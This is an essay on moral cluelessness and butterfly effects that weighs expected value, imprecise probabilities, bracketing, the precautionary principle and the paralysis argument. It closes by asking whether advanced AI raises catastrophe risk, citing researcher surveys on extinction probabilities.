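Much of the debate responds to James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), an attack on consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) set out his argument as follows. Actions that change who is born have massive consequences that nobody can trace, and so do the many trivial actions that lead up to them. The consequences we can foresee are "a drop in the ocean". If the actual consequences decide whether an action is right, we can hardly ever tell whether anybody acted rightly, including Hitler, since the Holocaust also changed who was born afterwards. But we can tell that Hitler acted wrongly, so consequentialism must be false.

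The obvious answer to Lenman is to judge actions by their expected value, the average value of their possible outcomes weighted by probability. Saving a drowning child has a foreseeable benefit of one life. If the unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, they cancel out in the average.

Lenman objects that this relies on the *principle of indifference*, which tells us to give two possibilities equal probabilities if we have no more reason to believe one than the other. The principle contradicts itself if we apply it to everything. Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) gives the example of somebody about to take a book from a shelf you know nothing about. The cover will be red or not red, so the probability of red seems to be one half. But if you list red, green, blue, yellow and "other", it seems to be one fifth.

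A similar problem arises with quantities. Suppose you know only that a car took between one and two hours to travel 60 km. If every duration is equally likely, the probability that its average speed was below 40 km/h is one half. But the speed must have been between 30 and 60 km/h, and if every speed is equally likely, the probability is one third.

If we have to give up the principle altogether, the defender of the large-impacts argument can no longer say that the errand is neutral, only that nobody knows how it affects the risk.

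### Cancelling on average

Greaves agrees with Lenman that the unforeseeable effects of ordinary actions are large. She also denies that they cancel out in fact. Suppose that helping an old lady across the road is worth 1, and that it has 10,000 later effects, each worth +1 or −1 as if by the toss of a coin. The average total of the later effects is zero, but the average distance of the total from zero is about

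√(2 × 10,000/π) ≈ 80

The later effects will almost certainly outweigh the help, and the probability that helping turns out better than not helping is only about 50.4%.

The expected value of helping is still 1. Greaves says in her lecture slides that the average net effect is zero, but its average magnitude is far from zero. The defender needs only the first claim. The help also doesn't count for less because larger invisible effects are at stake, since, as argued in the MIT notes, a human life does not become less valuable when other lives depend on the same choice.

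### A mirror image for every story

Greaves defends a restricted form of indifference to show that the effects cancel on average. We can tell countless stories in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. Each has an exact and equally plausible counterpart in which *not* helping her leads to the dictator. Greaves argues that in such cases, known as *simple cluelessness*, we should give each story and its counterpart equal probabilities.

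She admits that nobody has worked out exactly when indifference is legitimate, but thinks we can recognise some clear cases. If you know nothing about a coin except that it has two sides, one half is the only reasonable probability for heads. Medical statisticians often start from a similar assumption before looking at a trial's results, so anyone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice.

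For the traveller deciding whether to go out, there are four possibilities:

- a catastrophe happens either way
- no catastrophe happens either way
- a catastrophe happens only if the traveller goes out
- a catastrophe happens only if the traveller stays in

Unrestricted indifference would give each of these a probability of one quarter, and so make the risk of catastrophe 50%, which is absurd. The mirror-image argument implies only that the last two are equally probable. It also avoids the problem with the red book, because the last two remain equally probable when we divide catastrophes into wars, plagues and so on. A war that happens only if the traveller goes out has a counterpart that happens only if the traveller stays in.

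The errand's effect on the risk is the probability that a catastrophe happens only if the trip is made, minus the probability that it happens only if the trip is not made. When these probabilities are equal, the effect is zero, even if the trip is quite likely to decide whether a catastrophe happens.

Greaves assumes determinism, so she covers the case that Shiller's argument leaves out. Her argument concerns what the traveller can reasonably believe before acting, not what a better forecaster might know.

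Some consequentialists think they need no principle of indifference. On their view, the mere possibility that an errand will lead to a dictator is no reason against it. Whoever raises the possibility has to show that the risk is greater if the traveller goes out. This allows the traveller to ignore baseless stories, but it doesn't show that somebody who believes them is making a mistake. Greaves's argument does show this, because anyone who thinks going out is much more likely than staying home to lead to a dictator has to treat two equally supported stories differently.

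The symmetry is not perfect, because helping the old lady makes it more likely that you will become her friend or fall in love with her son, as Friederich (2025) notes in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*. He therefore proposes a looser test, under which cluelessness is simple if we have no reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of either action would systematically tend to be substantially better. The errand passes this test, although it may not be exactly neutral.

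Greaves counts known differences as foreseeable, however improbable they are. If the traveller has a fever during an epidemic, going out makes a worse epidemic slightly more likely, and there is no matching reason to think staying in would do the same. The traveller should count that risk, but can still ignore any effect on the weather in two hundred years.

### Reasons on both sides

For other choices, we have some specific reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one action would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of the alternative, some specific reason to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves calls this predicament *complex cluelessness*.

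Her main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators estimate how many young children the nets save, but saving children also affects the size of the population. The survivors may have children of their own, while parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) cites some studies in which the fall in births offsets the lives saved and others in which it offsets only some of them. A larger population may put more strain on the environment, but it may also produce more inventions. Each of these effects could slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction.

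Swapping "donate" and "don't donate" in the argument about the environment doesn't produce the argument about inventions. The two rely on different evidence and may differ greatly in strength. Greaves adds that no plausible principle requires us to give a claim and its denial equal probabilities whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

Friederich explains the difference between simple and complex cluelessness by the kinds of causes involved. Suppose Greaves stops to help the old lady and delays the traffic, so that two strangers meet and later have a son, Max. This link is *sensitive*, because it would have failed had any of countless other details been different. The link between a light switch and a lamp is *insensitive*, because it holds whatever the weather and whoever is in the room. We can have a specific reason to expect a distant effect only if the mechanism works in many different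 circumstances. Complex cluelessness therefore usually involves insensitive causes, and simple cluelessness sensitive ones.

There are exceptions. Friederich imagines somebody hurrying to catch a boat who comes to a fork with no signpost. Her choice of road reliably determines whether she catches the boat, but she has no reason to prefer either road, so her cluelessness is simple.

People can investigate insensitive effects. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, examined whether mosquito nets might make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, damage local markets for nets, cause unequal treatment or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. According to Friederich, it concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. Such research is harder for a policy without a track record. For example, scientists could study whether particles in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet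 by reflecting sunlight, but even a small trial might weaken the will to cut emissions.

### An arms cut in numbers

Friederich mentions that cuts in nuclear weapons can backfire, because a country that is less able to retaliate is a more tempting target for a first strike. Suppose, for illustration, that a proposed cut would make an accidental war less likely and a deliberate one more likely, but that the evidence supports only ranges. The figures show how the first nuclear war of the century might start:

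| | Without the cut | With the cut |
|---|---|---|
| By accident | 6% | 3% to 5% |
| Deliberately | 4% | 5% to 8% |
| Either way | 10% | 8% to 13% |

*Imprecise probabilities* represent this state of belief as the set of all probability functions that the evidence allows. Across this set, the effect of the cut on the risk of war ranges from a fall of two percentage points to a rise of three. The range includes zero, but there is no reason to favor zero over the other values.

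The traveller's probabilities can be imprecise too. For example, the evidence might allow any risk of catastrophe from 5% to 20%. But by the mirror-image argument, each probability function the evidence allows gives the same risk for going out as for staying in, so the change in risk is zero on all of them. Mogensen describes a similar example by the philosopher James Joyce, in which somebody draws a coin at random from an urn where every coin biased towards one side has a partner equally biased towards the other. You have no idea how biased the coin is, but the probability of each side is exactly one half because of this symmetry, which the arms cut lacks.

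We can tell a change of zero from an indeterminate one by adding a small benefit. If the errand is neutral for civilisation, wanting milk is reason enough to go. But suppose a better version of the arms cut is certain to reduce the risk by a further 0.1 points. The change in risk now ranges from −2.1 to +2.9 points, so it is still unclear whether the cut makes war more likely. *Should you go with your best guess* makes the same distinction. We may have no reason to consider most interventions good, bad or precisely neutral in expectation for the far future.

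Mogensen considers a permissive rule for such cases, the *maximality rule*, under which an action is acceptable unless some alternative has a higher expected value according to every function in the set. If only the risk of war matters, the rule allows the country either to make the cut or not. Mogensen applies it to a donor choosing between the Against Malaria Foundation, which can save a young child's life for about $4,500, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 to grant a critically ill child one wish. He concludes that a donor who wants only to do the most good need not prefer the malaria charity, because the long-run effects of its work are so uncertain. He concedes that he cannot prove that a rational donor's probabilities must be spread widely enough for this, and that he is inclined to think the malaria charity is the better choice anyway.

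A stricter rule is to compare the options' lowest expected values. Under this rule, we would reject the arms cut, because a 13% risk is worse than a 10% one. Ignorance itself would then be a reason for caution, but Mogensen replies that rationality surely doesn't require anyone to assume the worst.

The maximality rule can allow you to pass up a guaranteed profit, a problem Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose your probability of rain tomorrow ranges from 20% to 80%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and costs $10 if it rains, and a second bet has the opposite terms. Together they guarantee a profit of $5. But each bet has a negative expected value at some probabilities in your range, so the rule allows you to turn down both, one after the other.

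Some people therefore insist on precise probabilities even here. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) describes their approach as estimating the long-run effects and picking the option that is best in expectation. Greaves thinks this may turn out to be right, while Mogensen calls it naive. Someone who takes this approach to the arms cut would have to weigh the two mechanisms, and might settle on a risk of 10.5%. It would be a coincidence if they arrived at exactly 10%. So whether we use precise or imprecise probabilities, we may not simply assume that the effects of the cut cancel out.

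### What the defender gains

Complex cluelessness gives the defender a principled reason to treat a large development differently from an errand. If we know of some lasting mechanisms by which the development could raise the risk of catastrophe and others by which it could lower it, the mirror-image argument does not apply, and we have to examine those mechanisms.

But this doesn't show that the development is dangerous, because the arms cut might reduce the risk of war. To call it dangerous, the defender would need evidence that rules out the favourable part of the range. For instance, if research showed that the cut would raise the risk of a deliberate war to 8%, the total risk with the cut would be between 11% and 13%, and war would be more likely with the cut than without it on every function in the set.

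Imprecise probabilities also don't imply that a development is a high-variance action. The range from 8% to 13% reflects our uncertainty about one probability, not the spread of outcomes. We could be very unsure about the effects of a policy that in fact makes every outcome less extreme.

### Is going out for milk a simple case?

Yim (2019) argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is more of a problem than Greaves believes. The distinction is hard to keep sharp. Friederich calls it somewhat vague and gradual, and even going out for milk has some systematic effects. Buying milk supports dairy farming, which warms the climate, and it also adds slightly to economic activity, which might make civilisation richer and safer or bring dangerous technologies sooner. These specific reasons for and against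 buying milk are no more symmetrical than those about bednets.

A $2 carton is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the world's annual output of roughly $110 trillion. Suppose that doubling a year's output would change the probability of catastrophe by at most ten percentage points in either direction, and that smaller changes in output have proportional effects. The carton would then change that probability by at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

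Even a possible change of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ in either direction is not negligible for some purposes. Mogensen notes that, on some estimates of how many people could live in the future, changing the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ would matter more than saving billions of lives. Someone who accepts those estimates and wants only to maximise expected value may be unable to say whether buying milk is good or bad. But the butterfly-effect objection relies on the absurdity of treating an errand as a serious danger to civilisation, and a change this small does not make an errand a serious danger.

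Greaves gives everyday examples of complex cluelessness, such as choosing a job, having children or giving up caffeine. In these cases too, it matters which effects we are clueless about. A couple may have strong, conflicting reasons to expect that children will make them happy or unhappy, but no comparable reason to think their child will save or destroy civilisation.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

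We also have to allow for effects that nobody has imagined. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) uses this *unawareness* to argue for imprecise probabilities. If we know our list of possibilities is incomplete, any exact probability for the missing ones is arbitrary. The paper's model can include a "catchall" proposition for everything the agent hasn't thought of.

The mirror-image argument still holds for an errand when we can't imagine all the possible effects, because an unimagined chain of accidents could just as well begin with staying in. But a new technology may have unimagined effects that don't cancel out, and these could be benefits as well as harms. For example, the unforeseen damage to the ozone layer came from a mechanism specific to releasing chlorofluorocarbons, and not releasing them had no corresponding effect.

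### Setting aside what we are clueless about

Kollin and colleagues propose that we should base decisions on the consequences we are not clueless about and *bracket*, or set aside, the rest. In their version of the choice between charities, the nets are worth 10 to a child they save, and a wish is worth 1 to the child who receives it. Future generations lose 100 if the world runs out of resources and gain 50 if it doesn't. The probability of running out is 30% if you fund the wish, and anywhere from 30% to 80% if you fund the nets. The total expected value is 6 for the wish and between −60 and 15 for the nets, so neither charity is clearly better. If we bracket the effects on future generations, the nets are better, with a value of 10 compared to 1 for the wish.

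The example needs a small correction because its range starts at exactly 30%. This means the nets are never better for future generations than the wish, and are usually worse. By the paper's own definition, the wish is then clearly better for them, so there is nothing to bracket. A range from 20% to 80% would fix this.

There are two ways of bracketing. The *bottom-up* method sets aside each person for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on everyone else. The *top-down* method looks for the largest groups of people for whom the combined effect is clear. Impartial Partially (2026), in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a pseudonymous forum essay, discusses a case from the paper in which the two disagree. The benefits depend on an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1:

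| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, if the event happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, if it doesn't | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, if the event happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, if it doesn't | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The bottom-up method sets aside persons 2 and 3 and chooses A for the sake of person 1. But B produces a larger total whatever happens, so Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down method, which chooses B. *Impartial Partially* defends A because person 1 could object to B, while neither of the others has a clear reason to object to A. Respecting individual objections in this way seems to sacrifice a lot of good, since everybody knows beforehand that A will produce little more than half as much as B.

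Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the paper's authors, had earlier worried that we can divide up consequences in many ways and reach different conclusions about what to do. We could consider only the lives that the nets save, or only one wonderful future that the nets make slightly less likely. Impartial Partially answers that individual people are the natural units. But if even trivial actions change who will exist, few future people would exist under both options, so few could be compared. Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time instead, which avoids this difficulty but means we can no longer appeal to what each person could object to.

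DiGiovanni also doubted whether a choice based on bracketing is as compelling as one in which the other effects cancel in expectation. Impartial Partially replies that in both cases we have no long-run reason to favour either option. That may be enough for choosing a charity, but the difference between cancelling and bracketing is crucial for judging risk. If the effects cancel in expectation, the probability of catastrophe stays the same, whereas if we bracket them, it may have risen or fallen and we have only decided not to let this affect our choice. Bracketing a development's long-run effects therefore cannot show that the development is safe.

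Bracketing also offers little help when a catastrophe could come soon. Kollin and colleagues argue that it favours helping people now over trying to shape the far future. A commenter on the forum version of *Bracketing Cluelessness* objected that many people who worry about the far future also think AI is fairly likely to kill bednet recipients soon, so donors cannot bracket that danger as if it affected only future generations. The arms cut raises the same difficulty, because a nuclear war could kill almost anyone now alive, which makes it unclear for nearly every living person whether the cut is better or worse. The bottom-up method would set nearly all of these people aside, leaving almost nobody whose interests could guide the decision.

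## Does caution about large impacts mean never leaving the house?

The large-impacts argument is only about how likely a catastrophe is. To conclude that we should stay at home and do as little as possible, we also need a principle about how to act under risk. Some principles that people hold do seem to require this when nobody can foresee most of an action's effects: the precautionary principle, the view that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and the wish to be sure of making a good difference.

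### Better safe than sorry

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for regulating risks. Under a weak version, found in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stronger version, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, officials and activists as the Wingspread Declaration, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity that threatens health or the environment.

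In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes a strong version of the principle that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He calls this version "literally paralyzing" because doing nothing also creates risks. For example, a regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects, but some of them may die without it. The strong version therefore rules out both approving the drug and refusing to approve it. Sunstein does not object to the weak versions, since people sensibly buy smoke alarms without being certain of a fire.

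So the strong principle forbids the traveller from going out, which might spread an infection, and also from staying in, since a fire next door might then go unnoticed. This is the contradiction we found in the strict reading of the quip about the house, and it arises even without butterfly effects. Sunstein requires a possible risk to have some minimal scientific plausibility, which would exclude a story about milk leading to a dictator, but not the infection or the fire.

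Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks and overlook others. They mind losses from a change more than missing out on its benefits, and many believe nature is benign and that danger comes from human intervention. This may be why the quip about never leaving the house ignores the risks of staying home.

### Precaution only against ruin

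A narrower principle might avoid this problem. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) would require near-certainty of safety only for actions that threaten *ruin*, a loss from which there is no recovery, such as a species' extinction or a gambler's loss of all the money he has to bet. The threat must also be *systemic*, meaning that the harm can spread through the whole system instead of staying in one place.

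Their last condition is that the possible harm has *fat tails*, so that the largest single event can dominate the total. People's weights have thin tails, because nobody weighs ten times as much as the average adult. Wealth has fat tails, because one person can own more than the poorest two billion. For two independent losses X₁ and X₂ from the same distribution, the formal condition is that, when x is very large,

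P(X₁ + X₂ > x) ≈ 2 × P(X₁ > x)

In other words, when the total is huge, it is almost always because one of the two losses was huge. By contrast, in a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the total of two independent values is about 12 million times as likely to exceed 8 as a single value is, because two fairly large values are much more common than one enormous value.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that pandemics have fat tails. A disease and a daily commute might be equally dangerous to one person, but car accidents are not contagious, so if deaths suddenly rise far above normal, the disease is almost certainly responsible.

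Taleb and his co-authors treat ruin separately because small risks add up. If an action has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing ruin, the probability of surviving 10,000 such actions is 37%, and of surviving 50,000 is 0.7%. A society that accepts each of these risks because it is small will almost certainly be ruined eventually. This assumes the risks don't shrink. If each were half the previous one, their total would never exceed 1 in 5,000.

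Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely harmful because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can justify any nonzero probability of it. This brings the paralysis back, because the traveller can't completely rule out that going for milk will lead to human extinction, or that staying in will, so both options have infinite expected harm. They respond that some risks are practically zero, but if the harm is infinite, a probability of 10⁻³⁰ gives the same infinite expected harm as a probability of one half.

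It would be better to compare the probability of ruin under each option. If the errand's unforeseeable effects are merely chaotic, they don't change this comparison, and the traveller can go out. Avoiding ruin still can't take absolute priority over everything else, because then the tiniest foreseeable difference in risk would determine whether the traveller should go out.

### Crossing the road and scratching your nose

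Taleb and his co-authors reject the charge that their principle would stop people from crossing the road. People look before they cross, and one pedestrian's death doesn't cause others to walk into traffic and may make them more careful. Crossing a street doesn't risk human extinction. They call it an "inappropriate ego trip" to equate the risk of one's own death with the risk of extinction.

This is a good answer if the danger is being hit by a car. But the butterfly-effect objector worries that the pedestrian delays traffic and thereby changes who is born. Taleb and his co-authors discuss a similar worry, that you might end life on Earth by scratching your nose, which they call the "butterfly in China" fallacy.

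They answer in part that the butterfly effect belongs to systems with only a few variables. The Earth has a vast number of small-scale variables for each large-scale one, so they doubt that a small disturbance often affects anything large. This argument fits poorly with the physics. In the system Lorenz described in 1969, having many scales of motion made forecasts fail sooner, and the shell model of turbulence also has many scales. The argument also doesn't answer the point about conception, which doesn't depend on the weather.

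The other answer is that nature has survived trillions of small variations, so scratching your nose must be safe. If an event has the same small probability every year and hasn't happened in n years, we can be about 95% confident that its probability is below 3/n per year. If the record of survival is unbiased, three billion years of life would then imply that the annual risk of all life ending is below about one in a billion.

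But the record is biased, because nobody could observe an Earth on which life had ended. If life on each of a million planets had a 50% chance of ending in every 500 million years, about 15,600 of the planets would still have life after three billion years. Anyone living on one of them would find a perfect record of survival and might wrongly conclude that the planet was safe. Adding a trillion more small variations to the record would not remove this bias.

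Taleb and his co-authors criticise similar reasoning themselves. They reject the idea that an action is safe because it hasn't led to ruin so far, which they call the "Russian roulette fallacy". They allow that a very long history can count as evidence, but it is weak evidence if observers could only ever have seen survival. Disasters that fall short of ruin are more informative, because somebody can be around to study them. The fossil record contains several mass extinctions, which Taleb and his co-authors accept as evidence of fat tails on a global scale over millions of years.

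Life can also survive events that wipe out particular species, as it did when an impact killed off most of the dinosaurs. Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years, so even an unbiased record would only let us put an upper bound of about 1 in 100,000 on its annual risk of extinction.

Nearly all of this record also comes from a world without nuclear weapons or air travel. An errand in 10,000 BC could not have changed who was on duty at a missile-warning station. Taleb and his co-authors argue that greater connection between places dramatically increases the risk of extinction. In 2020, Taleb and colleagues added that the historical gaps between pandemics are a poor guide to today's risk, partly because of global transport. By the same formula, eighty years without a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states is compatible with an annual risk of almost 4%.

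They would do better to rely on Lorenz's point that a small disturbance can prevent a disaster as easily as cause one. This point applies just as well to a connected world full of missiles, and it doesn't depend on nature having been safe in the past.

### The dispute over modified crops

Taleb and his co-authors would allow small amounts of nuclear power, because the possible harm is mostly local and scientists have studied it thoroughly. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, because modified plants can breed with wild ones and nobody can then separate them. By 2014, nearly 90% of the corn and 94% of the soybeans in the United States were genetically modified. Taleb and his co-authors argue that in traditional breeding, changes start locally and the harmful ones die out, whereas a mistake in a modified crop could spread everywhere before anyone notices.

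Supporters of genetically modified crops answer that farmers have been altering plants for thousands of years, and that potatoes and tomatoes spread across the Old World without an environmental disaster. They also point to benefits such as golden rice, which contains a precursor of vitamin A. Taleb and his co-authors compare the argument that these crops would reduce hunger to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. Sunstein warns that strict controls can create new risks at least as probable as the ones they prevent, and he thinks the evidence on modified food can reasonably be read as showing this in some cases.

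Scientific bodies that have reviewed the approved genetically modified crops have generally found them no more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. Taleb and his co-authors would say that a lack of observed harm doesn't exclude a hidden risk, but that is equally true of most new things.

The weakest step in the case against modified crops is the claim that widespread effects on ecosystems and health are enough for the principle to apply. Harm must be able to spread widely to cause global ruin, but many things spread widely without threatening it. A blight in the 1840s destroyed Ireland's genetically uniform potatoes and led to about a million deaths, which shows that relying on one crop can be disastrous. But human extinction is a far greater harm, and someone would have to explain how a modified crop could cause it. Inferring a risk of ruin directly from widespread effects is very close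 to the large-impacts argument and has the same gap.

### Killing people by driving to the shop

Moral philosophy has an argument that really does seem to forbid leaving the house. Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, discuss it with one of the philosophers who developed it. The full version is in MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*. It is directed at people who reject consequentialism because they think it matters whether you do harm or merely allow it. In outline, the argument runs:

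1. An ordinary action causes many deaths and prevents many others, in ways that nobody can foresee.
2. You have no more reason to expect harm if you act than if you stay still.
3. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing equal harm.
4. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit.
5. Reasons to provide a benefit are no stronger than reasons to let an equal benefit happen.
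6. If you stay still, you merely allow whatever follows.
7. So you should do as little as possible.

The first premise relies on small delays changing who is born. MacAskill and Mogensen report that an American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime and about 3 in 1,000 accidents are fatal, so about one motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal accident. If a drive to the shop eventually leads to a hundred motorists being born in place of a hundred others, we should expect about one fatal accident that would not otherwise have happened, and about one fewer among the people they replaced.

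Common reactions to examples support the moral premises. In a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot, you are driving to save five people from the tide, but can reach them in time only by running over somebody on a narrow path. Most people think you must let the five drown. For the fifth premise, suppose you have the only vial of a medicine. You can use it to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five people you can't reach. You should hand it over, so a benefit doesn't count for more just because you provide it yourself.

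The conclusion follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that 1,000 people die and 1,000 people are saved whether you go out or stay in, and that a death you cause counts twice as much as a death you allow:

- go out: 1,000 × 1 − 1,000 × 2 = −1,000
- stay still: 1,000 × 1 − 1,000 × 1 = 0

Going out is worse by the equivalent of 1,000 lives, which outweighs the benefit of buying a carton of milk. This holds even though the errand changes neither the probability of any outcome nor the expected number of deaths, because if you go out, you will have caused the deaths.

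MacAskill and Mogensen use the absurd conclusion that we should stay at home to argue that something is wrong with the standard distinctions between doing and allowing harm, and between harming and benefiting. Defenders of these distinctions can respond in several ways.

One response, from Lenman, is to ignore consequences that even a conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that no single probability can separate foreseeable consequences from unforeseeable ones. If a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person is small enough to ignore, the same chance of killing a million people surely isn't. But Lenman could draw the line differently, and ignore a consequence only when the evidence gives no more reason to expect it from one option than from the other. He could then ignore the deaths that running an errand might eventually cause, but not the million deaths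 that pressing a button might cause.

Another response is that other people's free choices come between the errand and the deaths. MacAskill and Mogensen compare this to selling weapons to a brutal dictator who would otherwise buy them elsewhere. Making the sale seems wrong, even though the dictator does the killing. The comparison is not very close, because the arms dealer knows what the weapons are for.

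A more promising response is that the errand doesn't make anyone's prospects worse. Before you leave, each person is as likely to gain from your trip as to suffer from it, and you get the milk, so nobody has grounds to object. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with a self-driving ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save more people on board. Buying one might improve everyone's chances of survival but still seems wrong. But ordinary ambulances also kill a few bystanders by driving fast, and hardly anyone thinks towns should do without them. The special ambulance seems worse because it drives at a person in plain view, and going for milk involves nothing like that.

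One can also deny the sixth premise. Suppose an earthquake throws you on top of somebody who will suffocate unless you move. If you lie still, you seem to kill them rather than merely let them die. Staying at home also affects which people are born, so perhaps you cause those consequences too. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that they are "not totally confident" that the argument favours staying still. They suspect that if it doesn't, it would still require something almost as bad, such as living with as little planning and choice as possible. But if every way of living counts as doing harm on the same scale, the argument gives no reason to prefer one way to another.

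Their preferred solution is to devote your life to the long-term future, for instance by working to prevent an engineered pandemic. The expected benefits might then be large enough to outweigh the unforeseeable harms, but this would permit leaving the house only to serve future generations. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism*, a forum essay, explains the fourth premise by the ratio of benefit to harm. On its account, killing one person to save three is wrong because the ratio is too low, but killing one to save billions is permissible. For the errand, the ratio is about one to one. Work on pandemics could have a much higher ratio, but only if its expected benefit is many times the number of deaths it unforeseeably causes.

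### Wanting to be sure of making a good difference

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) distinguish two ways that a person who wants to do good can be averse to risk. They can be averse to risk in how well the world turns out, or to risk in how much difference they make to it. Only the second attitude, called *difference-making risk aversion*, is sensitive to butterfly effects.

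Suppose that one of two hidden states of the world, A or B, is the actual one, and that each is equally likely. The numbers give the total value of the future:

| Hidden state | Traveller stays in | Traveller goes out | Difference made by going out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| B | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Whether the traveller stays in or goes out, the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. Someone who cares only about how the world turns out will be indifferent, however risk-averse they are. But going out makes a difference of either +10 or −10, while staying in makes a difference of zero by definition. A traveller who is averse to risk in the difference they make will therefore stay in.

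Now suppose that the milk adds a small benefit x to the future in both states. Going out then gives equal chances of x and 10 + x, which is clearly better than equal chances of 0 and 10. But if the traveller counts losses twice as heavily as gains, going out is worthwhile only if

½(10 + x) − ½ × 2 × (10 − x) > 0

so x must be more than about 3.3. For any smaller benefit, the traveller turns down a better prospect for the world in order to avoid a risky difference. Greaves and her co-authors use a similar example to argue that this attitude can't come purely from wanting the world to go well.

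The attitude also leads to bad results when several people share it. In another of their examples, Rio and Renzo each choose between two projects. The safe project saves two lives but does a small harm, and the risky one saves either no lives or four, with equal probability. If both choose the risky project, exactly one of them will save four lives. Each prefers to be sure of making a difference and picks the safe project, so together they save four lives and do the small harm twice. If both had taken the risk, they would certainly have saved four lives without doing any harm.

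Greaves and her co-authors illustrate this kind of risk aversion with a donor called Evie, who believes that reducing the risk of human extinction does the most good on average. But her $1,000 might have only a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of preventing extinction, so she is tempted to support a global health charity, which is much more likely to achieve something. Many real donors reason like this. If Evie were instead averse to risk in how the world turns out, she might well have more reason to reduce the risk of extinction, although Greaves and her co-authors note that this aversion could also give her less reason to do so.

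Butterfly effects also undermine Evie's reason for choosing the health charity. Her donation, like the trip for milk, will change who is born, so she can't be confident that its total effect will be good. If she wants to be sure of not making things worse, her only remaining option is to do nothing.

Even that depends on treating "doing nothing" as a special baseline. If Evie compares each option with donating instead, doing nothing becomes the option that makes a risky difference. *Better difference-making views* suggests not giving inaction this special status, and ignoring which outcomes of different options occur in the same state. In the table, we could sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before subtracting, which compares 0 with 0 and 10 with 10. The difference made by going out is then zero, so the traveller can go and buy milk.

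### What the large-impacts argument needs

The butterfly effect is a serious problem for the paralysis argument's targets and for people like Evie, because their views treat inaction as special and depend on what would have happened otherwise. Someone who compares the outcome distributions of the available options avoids this problem, even if they care about extinction a thousand times as much as other people do. If the errand doesn't change the probability of extinction, that extra concern doesn't affect how the errand compares with staying home.

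The large-impacts argument doesn't depend on any of the views that lead to paralysis. Someone can believe that AI makes a catastrophe more likely without thinking that doing harm is worse than allowing it, or that new technologies should be presumed dangerous until shown to be safe. To conclude that the added risk is a reason for concern, they only need to prefer a lower probability of catastrophe, other things equal, and most people have that preference without being afraid to leave the house.

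The argument needs a reason to think that large impacts make catastrophe more likely, and the conditions that Taleb and his co-authors propose could help supply one. A development is more plausibly dangerous if its failures can spread everywhere, its worst failure could dwarf all the others, and nobody could undo the damage. Typical errands don't meet these conditions, but neither do many developments with very large impacts, such as the spread of literacy. A defender who relies on the conditions has to show that AI meets them, and the size of AI's impact isn't enough to show this.

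## Is advanced AI a high-variance development or only an unpredictable one?

If advanced AI were only unpredictable, with merely chaotic effects, a catastrophe would be exactly as likely with it as without it. Greaves's mirror-image argument supports the equivalent claim about an errand, that a catastrophe is equally likely whether or not someone runs it.

The argument doesn't work for AI. Suppose somebody uses an AI system to design a virus deadlier than any they could have designed alone. There is no equally plausible story in which the *absence* of AI gives them the same virus. But AI could also help scientists produce a vaccine in time, and that story has no equally plausible counterpart either. AI therefore resembles the arms cut more than the errand, because we have specific reasons to think that it changes the distribution of outcomes. We still need evidence to tell whether it makes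 the worst outcomes more likely.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

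One question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. In 2023 they were 5% and 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which also gives the wording. The change is smaller than the doubling of the median suggests, because people tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds.

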